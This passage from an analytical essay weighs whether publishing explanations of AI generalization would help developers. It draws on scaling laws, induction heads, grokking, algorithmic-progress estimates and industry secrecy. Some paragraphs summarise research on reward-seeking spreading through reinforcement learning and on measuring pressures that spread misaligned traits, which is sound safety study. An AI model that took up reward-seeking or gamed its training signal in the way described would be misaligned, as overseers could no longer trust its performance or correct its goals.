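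Yudkowsky's unpublished views seem to include two kinds of explanation. One is a list of capabilities that AGI needs and GPT-like systems lack, which would be a specification like Byrnes's, though perhaps a better one. The other is a set of specific ideas for reaching AGI other than by enlarging existing systems. A developer could presumably learn from these what to change, and the second premise is much more plausible for them.

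### A worked example

Soares remarked that many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think. Suppose an engineer wants to turn this into a training plan and can run a million practice attempts. Each attempt teaches the model a trick that works only on that task and a little of a general lesson that works on all tasks. Suppose also that the model learns tricks 100 times as fast as the general lesson, and that on each task it relies on whichever it has learned better.

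If she spreads the million attempts over ten tasks, each trick gets 100,000 attempts of practice. The model learns tricks 100 times as fast as the general lesson, so this counts for ten million. The general lesson gets practice from every attempt, which counts for only one million, so the model learns the tricks. With 1,000 tasks, each trick gets 1,000 attempts, which count for 100,000, and the model learns the general lesson instead. The switch happens at 100 tasks, on every task at once. A model trained on 90 tasks learns a collection of tricks, while one trained on 110 learns a general skill it can apply to new tasks.

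So the engineer should spread the same budget over more tasks. She should choose tasks that draw on the same underlying skills but differ enough on the surface that a trick for one fails on the next.

This advice was already familiar in 2022. OpenMind, the invented company in Soares's post, trains its systems in many different games and simulations, and he presents this as ordinary practice. Real developers do this too. According to NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, the company trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with reinforcement learning on 37 datasets, using 21 kinds of automatic checker and about 1.2 million attempts. *TRON* (2026), a paper about training models to reason about images, recommends making the set of training tasks "as diverse as possible" and provides 520 types. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*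 that gathering more of the web worked for earlier language models because almost every new page contained something novel, which kept the models from merely memorizing.

The engineer still needs two numbers, and Soares's remark doesn't help her estimate either. One is *r*, how many times faster the model learns tricks than the general lesson. The other is *c*, the fraction of general practice that carries over from one task to another. The general lesson wins when the number of tasks exceeds 1 + (*r* − 1)/*c*. The example assumed that all of the practice carries over, so with *r* at 100 the threshold was 100 tasks. If only a tenth carries over, the threshold rises to 991. If each task takes a team a week to build, that means about nineteen years of work instead of two.

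Researchers have begun to publish findings that could help developers choose training data. *TRON* reports that practice on an ability carries over better to other tasks that need the same ability than to tasks that only look similar, which suggests what kind of variety to add. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares two versions of a small open model, OLMo3-7B. One was first trained on varied worked examples and the other on similar ones, and then both went through the same reinforcement learning. The paper counts a problem as solved if the model gets it right at least once in eight attempts. On types of task that appeared in the reinforcement learning but not in the worked examples, the model trained on varied examples solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems. It solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other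 solved. It also did better on problems harder than any in either stage of training. A developer who already believed in variety could use this result, because it shows where in training to add variety and how much that might help.

### What would convince a sceptic

The commenter who asked Soares about the constants of intelligence wanted a reason to expect AI to pursue goals coherently no later than it surpasses humans at science. A sceptic could also ask for the constants in the worked example, *r* and *c*, which determine how many tasks it takes for the general lesson to win. An engineer deciding how many tasks to build needs the same two numbers. Anyone who withholds a mechanism therefore faces a dilemma, because the detail that would convince a sceptic may be the detail an engineer needs. Soares could safely publish the general idea because developers were already acting on it, but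 people who had heard it and disagreed needed more than that to change their minds.

One might reply that an explanation can have enough detail to persuade people without having the detail a developer would need. Perhaps someone could use a toy model in which capabilities jump suddenly to convince sceptics that jumps are real, without showing how to produce one in a large system.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, contains a toy model of reward-seeking, the habit of working out what will earn a high score and then doing it. The model is similar to the worked example but more complicated. Every attempt at a task relies either on reward-seeking or on a skill specific to that task. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, it takes over once training includes enough different tasks. The rarer reward-seeking is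 at the start, the more tasks it needs to take over, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

The author warns readers not to take the details too seriously, because the model makes strong, unrealistic assumptions and nobody has checked it against real training. A developer can't do much with it, but it also gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind, because the takeover follows from assumptions the sceptic can reject. The author proposes training small language models in which researchers can measure how much each habit helps and how well it carries over, then trying to measure the same things in the largest training runs. Measurements that could persuade a sceptic would also make the model more useful to a developer, by showing which tasks teach skills that carry over to others.

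Toy models can also lead quite directly to practical methods. *Neural Thickets* (2026) starts with a minimal setting, in which a network predicts one-dimensional signals, and ends with a practical training algorithm for large language models. In the experiment with deep networks, anyone who doubted the jump would need to know the depth and the three techniques to reproduce it, and that is also all an engineer would need to know to use it.

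The best support for the reply is how little engineers trust small results. Eugene Vinitsky, who works on reinforcement learning, asks why the field still relies on variants of PPO, an algorithm from around 2016. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that better algorithms may well exist, but that researchers don't know how to turn results on standard tests into clear claims about which algorithm is better. A higher score on Atari games matters to researchers only if the improvement carries over to some harder problem, and readers of a paper can't tell whether it will. If he is right, a toy model could show a sudden jump and give developers almost nothing they would act on. A sceptic could doubt for the same reason that the jump would carry over, but would have to concede that sudden jumps are possible in principle.

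Vinitsky's argument also makes some predictive laws look more dangerous to publish. A theory that predicted which results from small systems would carry over to large ones would be very valuable to developers, even if it contained no advice on changing training, because they could test ideas cheaply on small systems and scale up only the ones that would work. A correct account of when capabilities generalize might well be such a theory.

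It is easier to persuade a sceptic without giving developers usable detail when the sceptic already expects capabilities to generalize and doubts only that alignment will lag behind. Such a sceptic needs evidence about what happens to a system's goals, which researchers can study without finding out how to cause a leap in capabilities. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a quantitative framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its purpose is to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits. A developer might use the same measurements to spread a useful habit of reasoning, but developers can already do that directly by rewarding success on the task. The framework probably adds more to their understanding of harmful traits, which they don't set out to reward.

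## What developers did with earlier explanations of generalization

Researchers have published explanations of how language models acquire their abilities for years, so developers have had time to use them. The best-known explanations concern scaling laws, emergent abilities, induction heads and grokking. The second premise has more support if developers used these explanations to build more capable AI than if they read them and carried on as before.

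### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls along a power law as developers add parameters, training text or computation, meaning that each doubling lowers the loss by the same proportion. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The researchers recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

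Developers trained their models much as Kaplan and colleagues recommended. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), OpenAI gave GPT-3 about 1.7 tokens of training text per parameter and Google gave PaLM 1.44, both close to the recommended ratio.

Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. A developer with ten times the computing budget should therefore train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters and which developers lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning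 rate schedule for every run. They estimated the results of short runs from measurements taken partway through long ones, before the learning rate had come down, which skewed their estimate of how much text a larger model needs.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the model trains on more text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can reduce one term only by letting the other rise.

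To test the formula, DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla, on roughly the budget it had spent on an earlier one, Gopher. The formula gives these losses for the two models, with small discrepancies from rounding:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Operations (6*ND*) | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
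| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher's limited training text added almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. By the same formula, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, still worse than Chinchilla's. A developer could have reached Gopher's loss with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a third of what DeepMind used.

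This was a large gain for a change that required no new kind of network. Human forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla exceeded it. DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a better optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and stored some numbers more precisely, and these changes produced some of the gain. The comparison also involves only two large training runs. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a similar figure for the new ratio alone, estimating that it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and about 4 for models the size of PaLM.

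Developers no longer follow the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because it minimizes only the compute used in training. A smaller model takes less compute each time somebody uses it, so training one for much longer than the formula recommends can be worthwhile. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 290 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows that longer training is also worthwhile when a developer plans to sample many answers from the model to each question. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the formula to developers who must repeat text because they are running out of it. Its version adds a term for overfitting and gives the same results as Hoffmann's when text is plentiful. A formula for dividing a budget is still useful to developers, though the numbers have changed.

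For years developers used scaling laws without knowing why they worked. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the exponents in these laws for any modern language model. Their theory predicts the exponents when the amount of training text is the limiting factor. It uses two measurable properties of language, which are how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them and how much each additional token of context reduces uncertainty about the next token.

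Developers got their gain from the constants years before anyone had a causal explanation. That makes it look more dangerous to give out the constants of intelligence, which the commenter asked Soares for, than to explain the reasons behind them. A wrong explanation also led large developers to train models on too little text for two years, and by the estimates above the largest models used up to four times the computation they needed.

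### Emergent abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer who can predict it may still not know when a model will learn to add long numbers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. A theory of sudden generalization should explain this kind of surprise.

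In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps are an artifact of how researchers score models. Suppose a model earns a point only if it gets all ten digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores about 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it scores 11 per cent, at 90 per cent it scores 35 per cent, and at 98 per cent it scores 82 per cent. The score rises sharply although the underlying skill improves steadily, and a researcher who counted correct digits would have seen no jump.

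The choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, and that threshold remains under any metric. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. In some experiments, for instance, training runs that differ only in their starting random numbers split into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

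Researchers have also made some progress in predicting sudden jumps in ability. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a particular task, makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computation would have the ability.

A developer would learn a good deal from this work about how to measure her models, but little about how to build them. In the pattern Wei and colleagues describe, the only factor she could change is size, which developers were already increasing as fast as they could afford. Schaeffer recommends a different way of scoring, which can help an engineer notice earlier that an idea is working but doesn't help her come up with one. The result about layers does identify a cause she controls. However, Gopher and Chinchilla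 already had 80 layers each, so she would need to know which useful ability requires more than that.

The dispute does affect the argument for secrecy in another way, because if a jump comes only from the scoring, there is no hidden mechanism for anyone to reveal.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) studied a jump that developers can see in the training loss. Early in training, language models of every size with more than one layer suddenly become much better at in-context learning, which means using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. The mechanism the paper proposed for this jump is one of the closest published explanations to the one that Yudkowsky declined to give.

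The mechanism is a circuit of two attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier positions in the text. Suppose an article mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats the name "Ada". A head in one layer copies into each position a record of the word before it, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" preceded it. When the model reaches the second "Ada", a head in a later layer, which Olsson and colleagues call the induction head, looks for positions with that record. It finds "Lovelace" and raises the probability that the same word comes next. The circuit needs two layers because the later head uses what the earlier one has written, which explains why one-layer models never show the jump.

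The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random strings that did not appear in the model's training data, so it is a small example of real generalization. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models through training and disabled attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. Disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. When they altered the network so that the heads could form at a different time, the jump in in-context learning shifted by the same amount. They had only correlations for large models, and they described their case as preliminary.

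Nine months later, academics were using it to design networks. In a transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two miniature tests that Olsson's team had linked to in-context learning. One asks the model to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in a sequence of 30 tokens. Attention scored 100 per cent, while two existing state space models scored 35.6 and 6.8 per cent. Guessing would score 5 per cent.

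Fu and colleagues inferred from these failures that the existing designs could not store what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a sequence. They designed a layer, H3, to do both. It has one memory that shifts by one place at each step, which lets it detect the event, and another that holds what followed. It compares tokens by multiplying the contents of memory by the current input. H3 scored 100 per cent on the test.

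H3 also did better than the older designs on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At about 125 million parameters, the older designs had perplexities of 24.9 and 24.0, H3 had 21.0, and the transformer, which uses ordinary attention, had 20.6. When Fu and colleagues put two attention layers back in, H3 reached 19.6 and beat the transformer. But the older design that had scored 6.8 per cent on the recall test reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers, so once a model had a little ordinary attention, the layer inspired by induction heads lowered perplexity by only 0.2.

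Two later designs built on this work, and Tri Dao co-authored both papers, as he had H3's. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) chose their design using a larger set of recall and induction tests. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less computation. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) used two tasks, one of them induction, to show what earlier state space models lacked. Those models applied the same fixed rule to every token. Gu and Dao let the rule depend on the token, so the model could keep relevant information and discard the rest. Mamba solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens. A Mamba language model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

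Large developers now combine descendants of Mamba with attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that replace most attention layers with layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, because these need a constant amount of memory while generating text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) applies the design to a model with 550 billion parameters and reports five times the throughput of other leading open models at equal accuracy. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models are hybrids too. *Mamba-3* (2026) adds a more powerful way of updating the summary.

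*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the explanation of induction heads as a clear case in which understanding a network led to a better one, and the papers themselves support that. But state space models existed before anyone described induction heads, and only part of the fivefold gain comes from Mamba, because NVIDIA combines Mamba-2 with several other efficiency measures. The gain is also mainly in the cost of running a model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares designs at 1 billion parameters on mathematics, code and question answering, and a hybrid with Mamba-2 did slightly worse than a plain transformer on all three. A hybrid with a rival design, Gated DeltaNet, did slightly better.

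Hybrids also still use attention for retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that their less compute-intensive layers help work out what to look for, and the attention layers then retrieve it. Researchers spent years trying to build the ability in Olsson's circuit into a layer that needs less compute, and developers ended up keeping some attention layers.

Fu and his successors used the explanation to identify which ability a rival design lacked and to test for it in minutes on a tiny model. They didn't need to know why the ability appears suddenly, or when. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) have since studied that question in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They prove that training a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of its parameter space, and find that only three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. The time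 until it appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. Developers already tend to train on short texts first and longer ones later, as an engineer might conclude from this result, but they do so because short texts are cheaper.

### Grokking

Grokking is delayed generalization. For example, a small network might train repeatedly on the same few examples of addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. It soon gets every training example right but still gets new ones wrong. After a long period with no apparent improvement, it starts getting the new ones right too.

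Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm that such a network learns. It represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and turns addition into rotation. To combine two angles it relies on identities from school trigonometry such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

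which lets it find the cosine of a sum by multiplying quantities it already has for each number. Nanda and colleagues could then measure how much of this machinery existed at each moment of training. They found that the network first memorizes the examples, then gradually builds the rotation circuit during the apparent plateau, and finally clears away what it had memorized. The jump in the score comes at the end of a continuous process.

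Later work explained when grokking happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes an account by Varma and colleagues in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one. Training usually includes a penalty on large parameters, and the generalizing circuit gets the same answers with smaller ones, so it eventually dominates. Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two effects that nobody had reported, including that a network can lose the general solution again, and confirmed both in experiments. Liu and colleagues could cause or prevent grokking by changing the initial size of the parameters.

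For clock arithmetic, then, researchers have the kind of full mechanism that Soares's post lacks: a cause, predictions that came true, and factors an engineer can adjust. But developers don't need a better way to add hours on a clock, so the findings that might be useful to them are the general ones about what makes a network switch from memorizing to generalizing.

People have tried to use earlier explanations of generalization to speed up training. Some small networks generalize only long after they have memorized their training data, which is called grokking. Grokfast, a method that Jaerin Lee and colleagues published in 2024, amplifies the slowly changing part of a network's gradient updates, and it made small networks grok modular arithmetic up to about fifty times sooner. That isn't evidence of a similar gain for a large language model. Grokking in these experiments needs a small dataset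 and many repetitions, whereas every run that Hoffmann and colleagues analysed ended before one full pass through its data. A model that seldom sees the same text twice has less opportunity to memorize it long before generalizing.

This may change as developers run short of new text. *Practical Scaling Laws* advises developers to repeat data more often as data becomes more expensive, which would bring training a little closer to the conditions in which researchers observe grokking. Soares warned in 2018 that an insight might become useful only years later, and grokking is a plausible candidate.

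### What a single idea is worth

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much individual innovations have contributed to training efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together produced a gain of only 7.9 times, because their effects partly overlap.

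They looked for the rest in innovations whose value grows with scale, and found two, the transformer and the switch from Kaplan's ratio to Hoffmann's. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. They estimate that, at the scale of 2023, the transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the new ratio a factor of 3.7, out of a total of 3,360. If each doubling counts equally, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gain, the new ratio for 16, and everything else for 12.

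The transformer's 352 is by far the least certain number here. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTMs in these experiments used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the result for 2023 extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. Scher and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at only 7.2. The two figures conflict less than they seem to if the advantage grows with scale, as it did within the experiments, from 7.9 at one level of performance to 29 at a better one. But the gap between them is a good reason not to rely much on any single multiplier.

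The figure for the ratio is more secure, since three calculations put it between roughly two and four, and it applies to something that was an explanation. At the threefold yearly progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a factor of 3.7 equals about fourteen months of progress. The estimate in the Epoch AI article is closer to tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, the same factor equals seven months. Either gain would matter to someone who wants alignment research to have more time.

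By Gundlach's figures, most ideas produced much smaller gains than that. The transformer produced the largest, and it did not come from a theory of generalization. Its designers wanted to train translation systems faster by processing all the words of a sentence at once. An insight picked at random would probably produce a gain below a factor of two, with a small chance of an enormous one. The case for withholding the mechanism therefore depends mostly on that small chance and on any reason its holder has to think this insight is exceptional.

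Other researchers think better data matters more than better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of successive years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Beren Millidge reaches the same conclusion in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he sees signs that methods have begun to matter more. Much of the improvement in text came from trying out filters and keeping the ones that worked, which requires patience and computing power more than theory. However, Patel and Han think better methods were valuable mainly because they let developers use far more computation without training breaking down, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure.

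If the best ideas help mainly at large scale, the largest developers gain the most from them. These ideas may also be hard to recognize, because their benefits would look modest in a small trial. Gundlach and colleagues even allow for ideas that do harm at small scale but help at large scale. An engineer who read about a mechanism in a published paper might therefore have to spend a lot of money to confirm it.

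*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals computation multiplied by the smaller of computation and algorithm quality. With 10 units of computation, algorithms of quality 10 and 100 both give a capability of 100. With 100 units, they give 1,000 and 10,000. The paper also gives another possible interpretation of the evidence, which is that developers found ideas for large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such ideas. If so, nobody has yet searched hard for an explanation that helps small systems, and a developer who is short of computers might still benefit from one.

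### The explanations that led nowhere

People remember an explanation better if something came of it, so famous cases make the second premise look stronger than it is. For this reason, it is worth looking for explanations that many researchers knew but developers had little use for.

The lottery ticket hypothesis partly explains why large networks learn so easily. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that a trained network often contains a much smaller one, sometimes a tenth of the size, that could have learned the task equally well alone if it had started from the same initial values. A larger network contains more of these candidates, so it is more likely to include one that learns well. Training only the smaller network would cost much less, but Frankle and Carbin found it by training the large network first and seeing which connections mattered, so a developer has to pay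 to train the large network before saving any money. Their discovery led to a great deal of research, but developers don't usually train large language models this way.

Developers also got little from the work on emergent abilities or from the rotation circuit that Nanda and colleagues found, at least as a guide to building language models. Cagnetta's theory of the scaling exponents may turn out to be useful, but developers had already measured the exponents and used them to decide how to spend their money. These explanations are at least as good scientifically as Hoffmann's formula. The lottery ticket hypothesis is a deeper idea than Hoffmann's recommended ratio of text to parameters, but developers got far more from the ratio.

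A developer can use an idea without telling anyone, and outsiders would then wrongly conclude that it didn't help. They can just as easily credit a theory that played no part, because researchers who have built a working system like to cite a theory that makes its success look inevitable.

Even so, engineers could use each explanation that preceded measurable gains either to set a quantity they were already choosing or to identify an ability their design lacked, and they could test it with few resources. Hoffmann's formula helped them set a quantity and brought a gain immediately. The explanation of induction heads helped them identify a missing ability, but getting from Olsson's paper to a model of 550 billion parameters took more than four years and several redesigns. Explanations of how a capability forms inside a network, or why it appears suddenly, helped less, even when they were correct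 and complete.

A mechanism for the sharp left turn might or might not help developers. An account of why general thinking beats a collection of tricks might help them as little as the clock circuit did, but one that also gave the number of tasks needed would be more like Hoffmann's formula. Yudkowsky's list of missing capabilities would resemble the tests that Fu and colleagues borrowed from Olsson's team. Using two such tests, a few academics developed a better layer within nine months.

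## What AI developers already pursue, publish and act on

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, chose to publish the explanation of induction heads that Fu and his colleagues used. Developers already want AI to be as general as possible, but they publish less of what they learn about achieving this than they did in 2022. This weakens an argument that a critic of secrecy might make, that Anthropic's choice is typical and one more explanation would make little difference because developers already pursue generality and publish much of what they learn.

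OpenAI's mission, according to its 2018 charter, is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Chinese company DeepSeek calls AGI its ultimate goal in the technical report on its V3 model. So publishing a theory of how capabilities generalize would not give these developers the idea of making AI general.

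But developers can make AI general without such a theory, by training a model on so many kinds of task that few are left out. Alternatively, they can look for a training method that makes practice on one task improve performance on others. Understanding the mechanism behind the sharp left turn would help most with this second approach.

### Sutskever's interview of November 2025

Ilya Sutskever thinks developers have relied too heavily on the first approach. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI models did so well on tests and so much less well at ordinary work. Sutskever gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while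 fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

Sutskever had heard that every company had a team that kept adding new reinforcement learning tasks, and he suspected that these teams were taking inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the tests they wanted the next model to do well on. This would matter less if skills carried over better from one task to another. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He said the most fundamental problem was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

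Sutskever thought evolution might explain this advantage in sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models need. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning. He thought part of it was an inner sense of how well one is doing, which lets a teenager notice her own driving mistakes and be ready for the road after about ten hours. The equivalent in machine learning is called a value function. However, he said a value function would only speed up training and that developers could achieve the same results without one, so the missing principle he had in mind must be something else.

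Patel then asked how developers should change their training to get what people have. Sutskever said he had a lot of opinions about this but didn't explain them, saying that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them". He thought the human example showed that it could be done, though it might be harder if neurons do more computation than people think.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had reached much the same point in 2021, when Ngo asked what makes humans so capable and Yudkowsky declined to share his ideas, citing the good of the Earth. Sutskever cited only "circumstances", but he also said SSI differs from other companies mainly in its technical approach, so he was probably thinking of his rivals.

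The interview weakens the third premise, that developers lack the mechanism and would not soon find it, because a leading researcher whose company has raised $3 billion is already looking for it. The interview also somewhat supports the second premise, that a developer could use the mechanism, because this researcher has spent his career building these systems and apparently thinks the answer is worth keeping from competitors.

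Secrecy can also hide the lack of an answer. One commenter on the interview guessed that SSI had no excellent ideas that OpenAI and Google DeepMind lacked, and that secrecy conveniently hid this as well as protecting trade secrets. Patel raised a similar doubt with Sutskever, noting that SSI's co-founder and previous chief executive had recently left for Meta, which seemed unlikely if the company was making many breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Meta had offered to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He said that he had refused, but that his co-founder had in some sense accepted and had been able to cash in quickly.

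Sutskever says only that SSI has some promising ideas about generalization and is trying to find out whether they are correct. A rival who heard them would still have to run the experiments. Yudkowsky's 2021 ideas may also be untested, and he has much less money to test them.

Sutskever and Soares also expect different things from better generalization. Soares expects capabilities to generalize while alignment falls behind. Sutskever suggested that alignment is difficult partly because models learn human values unreliably, which would be an example of poor generalization. He asked what would happen if generalization were much better, and said that nobody could answer this yet. If he is right about why alignment is difficult, explaining generalization could help developers with alignment as well as capability, and the fifth premise would be harder to defend.

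Developers have made a great deal of progress since then, whether or not they can explain how capabilities generalize. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development, up from almost none in February, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when Claude takes it from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work. The figure doesn't show whether Claude had become better at generalizing or had only trained on more kinds of research task.

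### What developers publish

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and all their rivals could use it. In the spring of 2025, a researcher at Google DeepMind told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to the article, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now waits six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Researchers also often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, and its sources said the aim was to protect the company's lead. If progress is threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a six-month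 delay is equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in computation.

Other developers have also become less open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers at five AI conferences with an author from industry has fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers document their methods better than earlier ones did. The researchers suggest that these may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds, in which case companies are holding back the papers that would interest their competitors most. Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, reported that by June 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity, was encouraging academics to publish more openly in response to these cutbacks.

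The broadest measure of openness is an annual index from Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. It fell partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies that all scored below average. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly as many as Chinchilla, but gave no figure in 2025.

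The total score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is not a very good guide to whether developers share ideas about generalization, because many of the indicators concern subjects such as water use, customers and whistleblower protection. Only seven cover the model's basic design and training methods. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies scored zero on the four of these that make up the model information category. Another twenty indicators concern training data, which companies have been reluctant to discuss since the index began. Developers also seldom release their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

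Chinese developers are more open about their methods than their scores suggest. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, although both let anyone download their models' weights (the trained parameters). DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1 explains how the company trained it and describes approaches that failed. Patel mentioned one of these to Sutskever, saying that DeepSeek had found it hard to predict from half-finished reasoning whether the answer would be right, as a value function must. Sutskever thought this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, described in its 2025 report on Kimi K2 how it had modified an optimizer to train a trillion-parameter model stably.

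These companies reveal much less about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An engineer could therefore learn from such releases how to design a network and set up its training, but not exactly what data to train it on.

### How methods spread without papers

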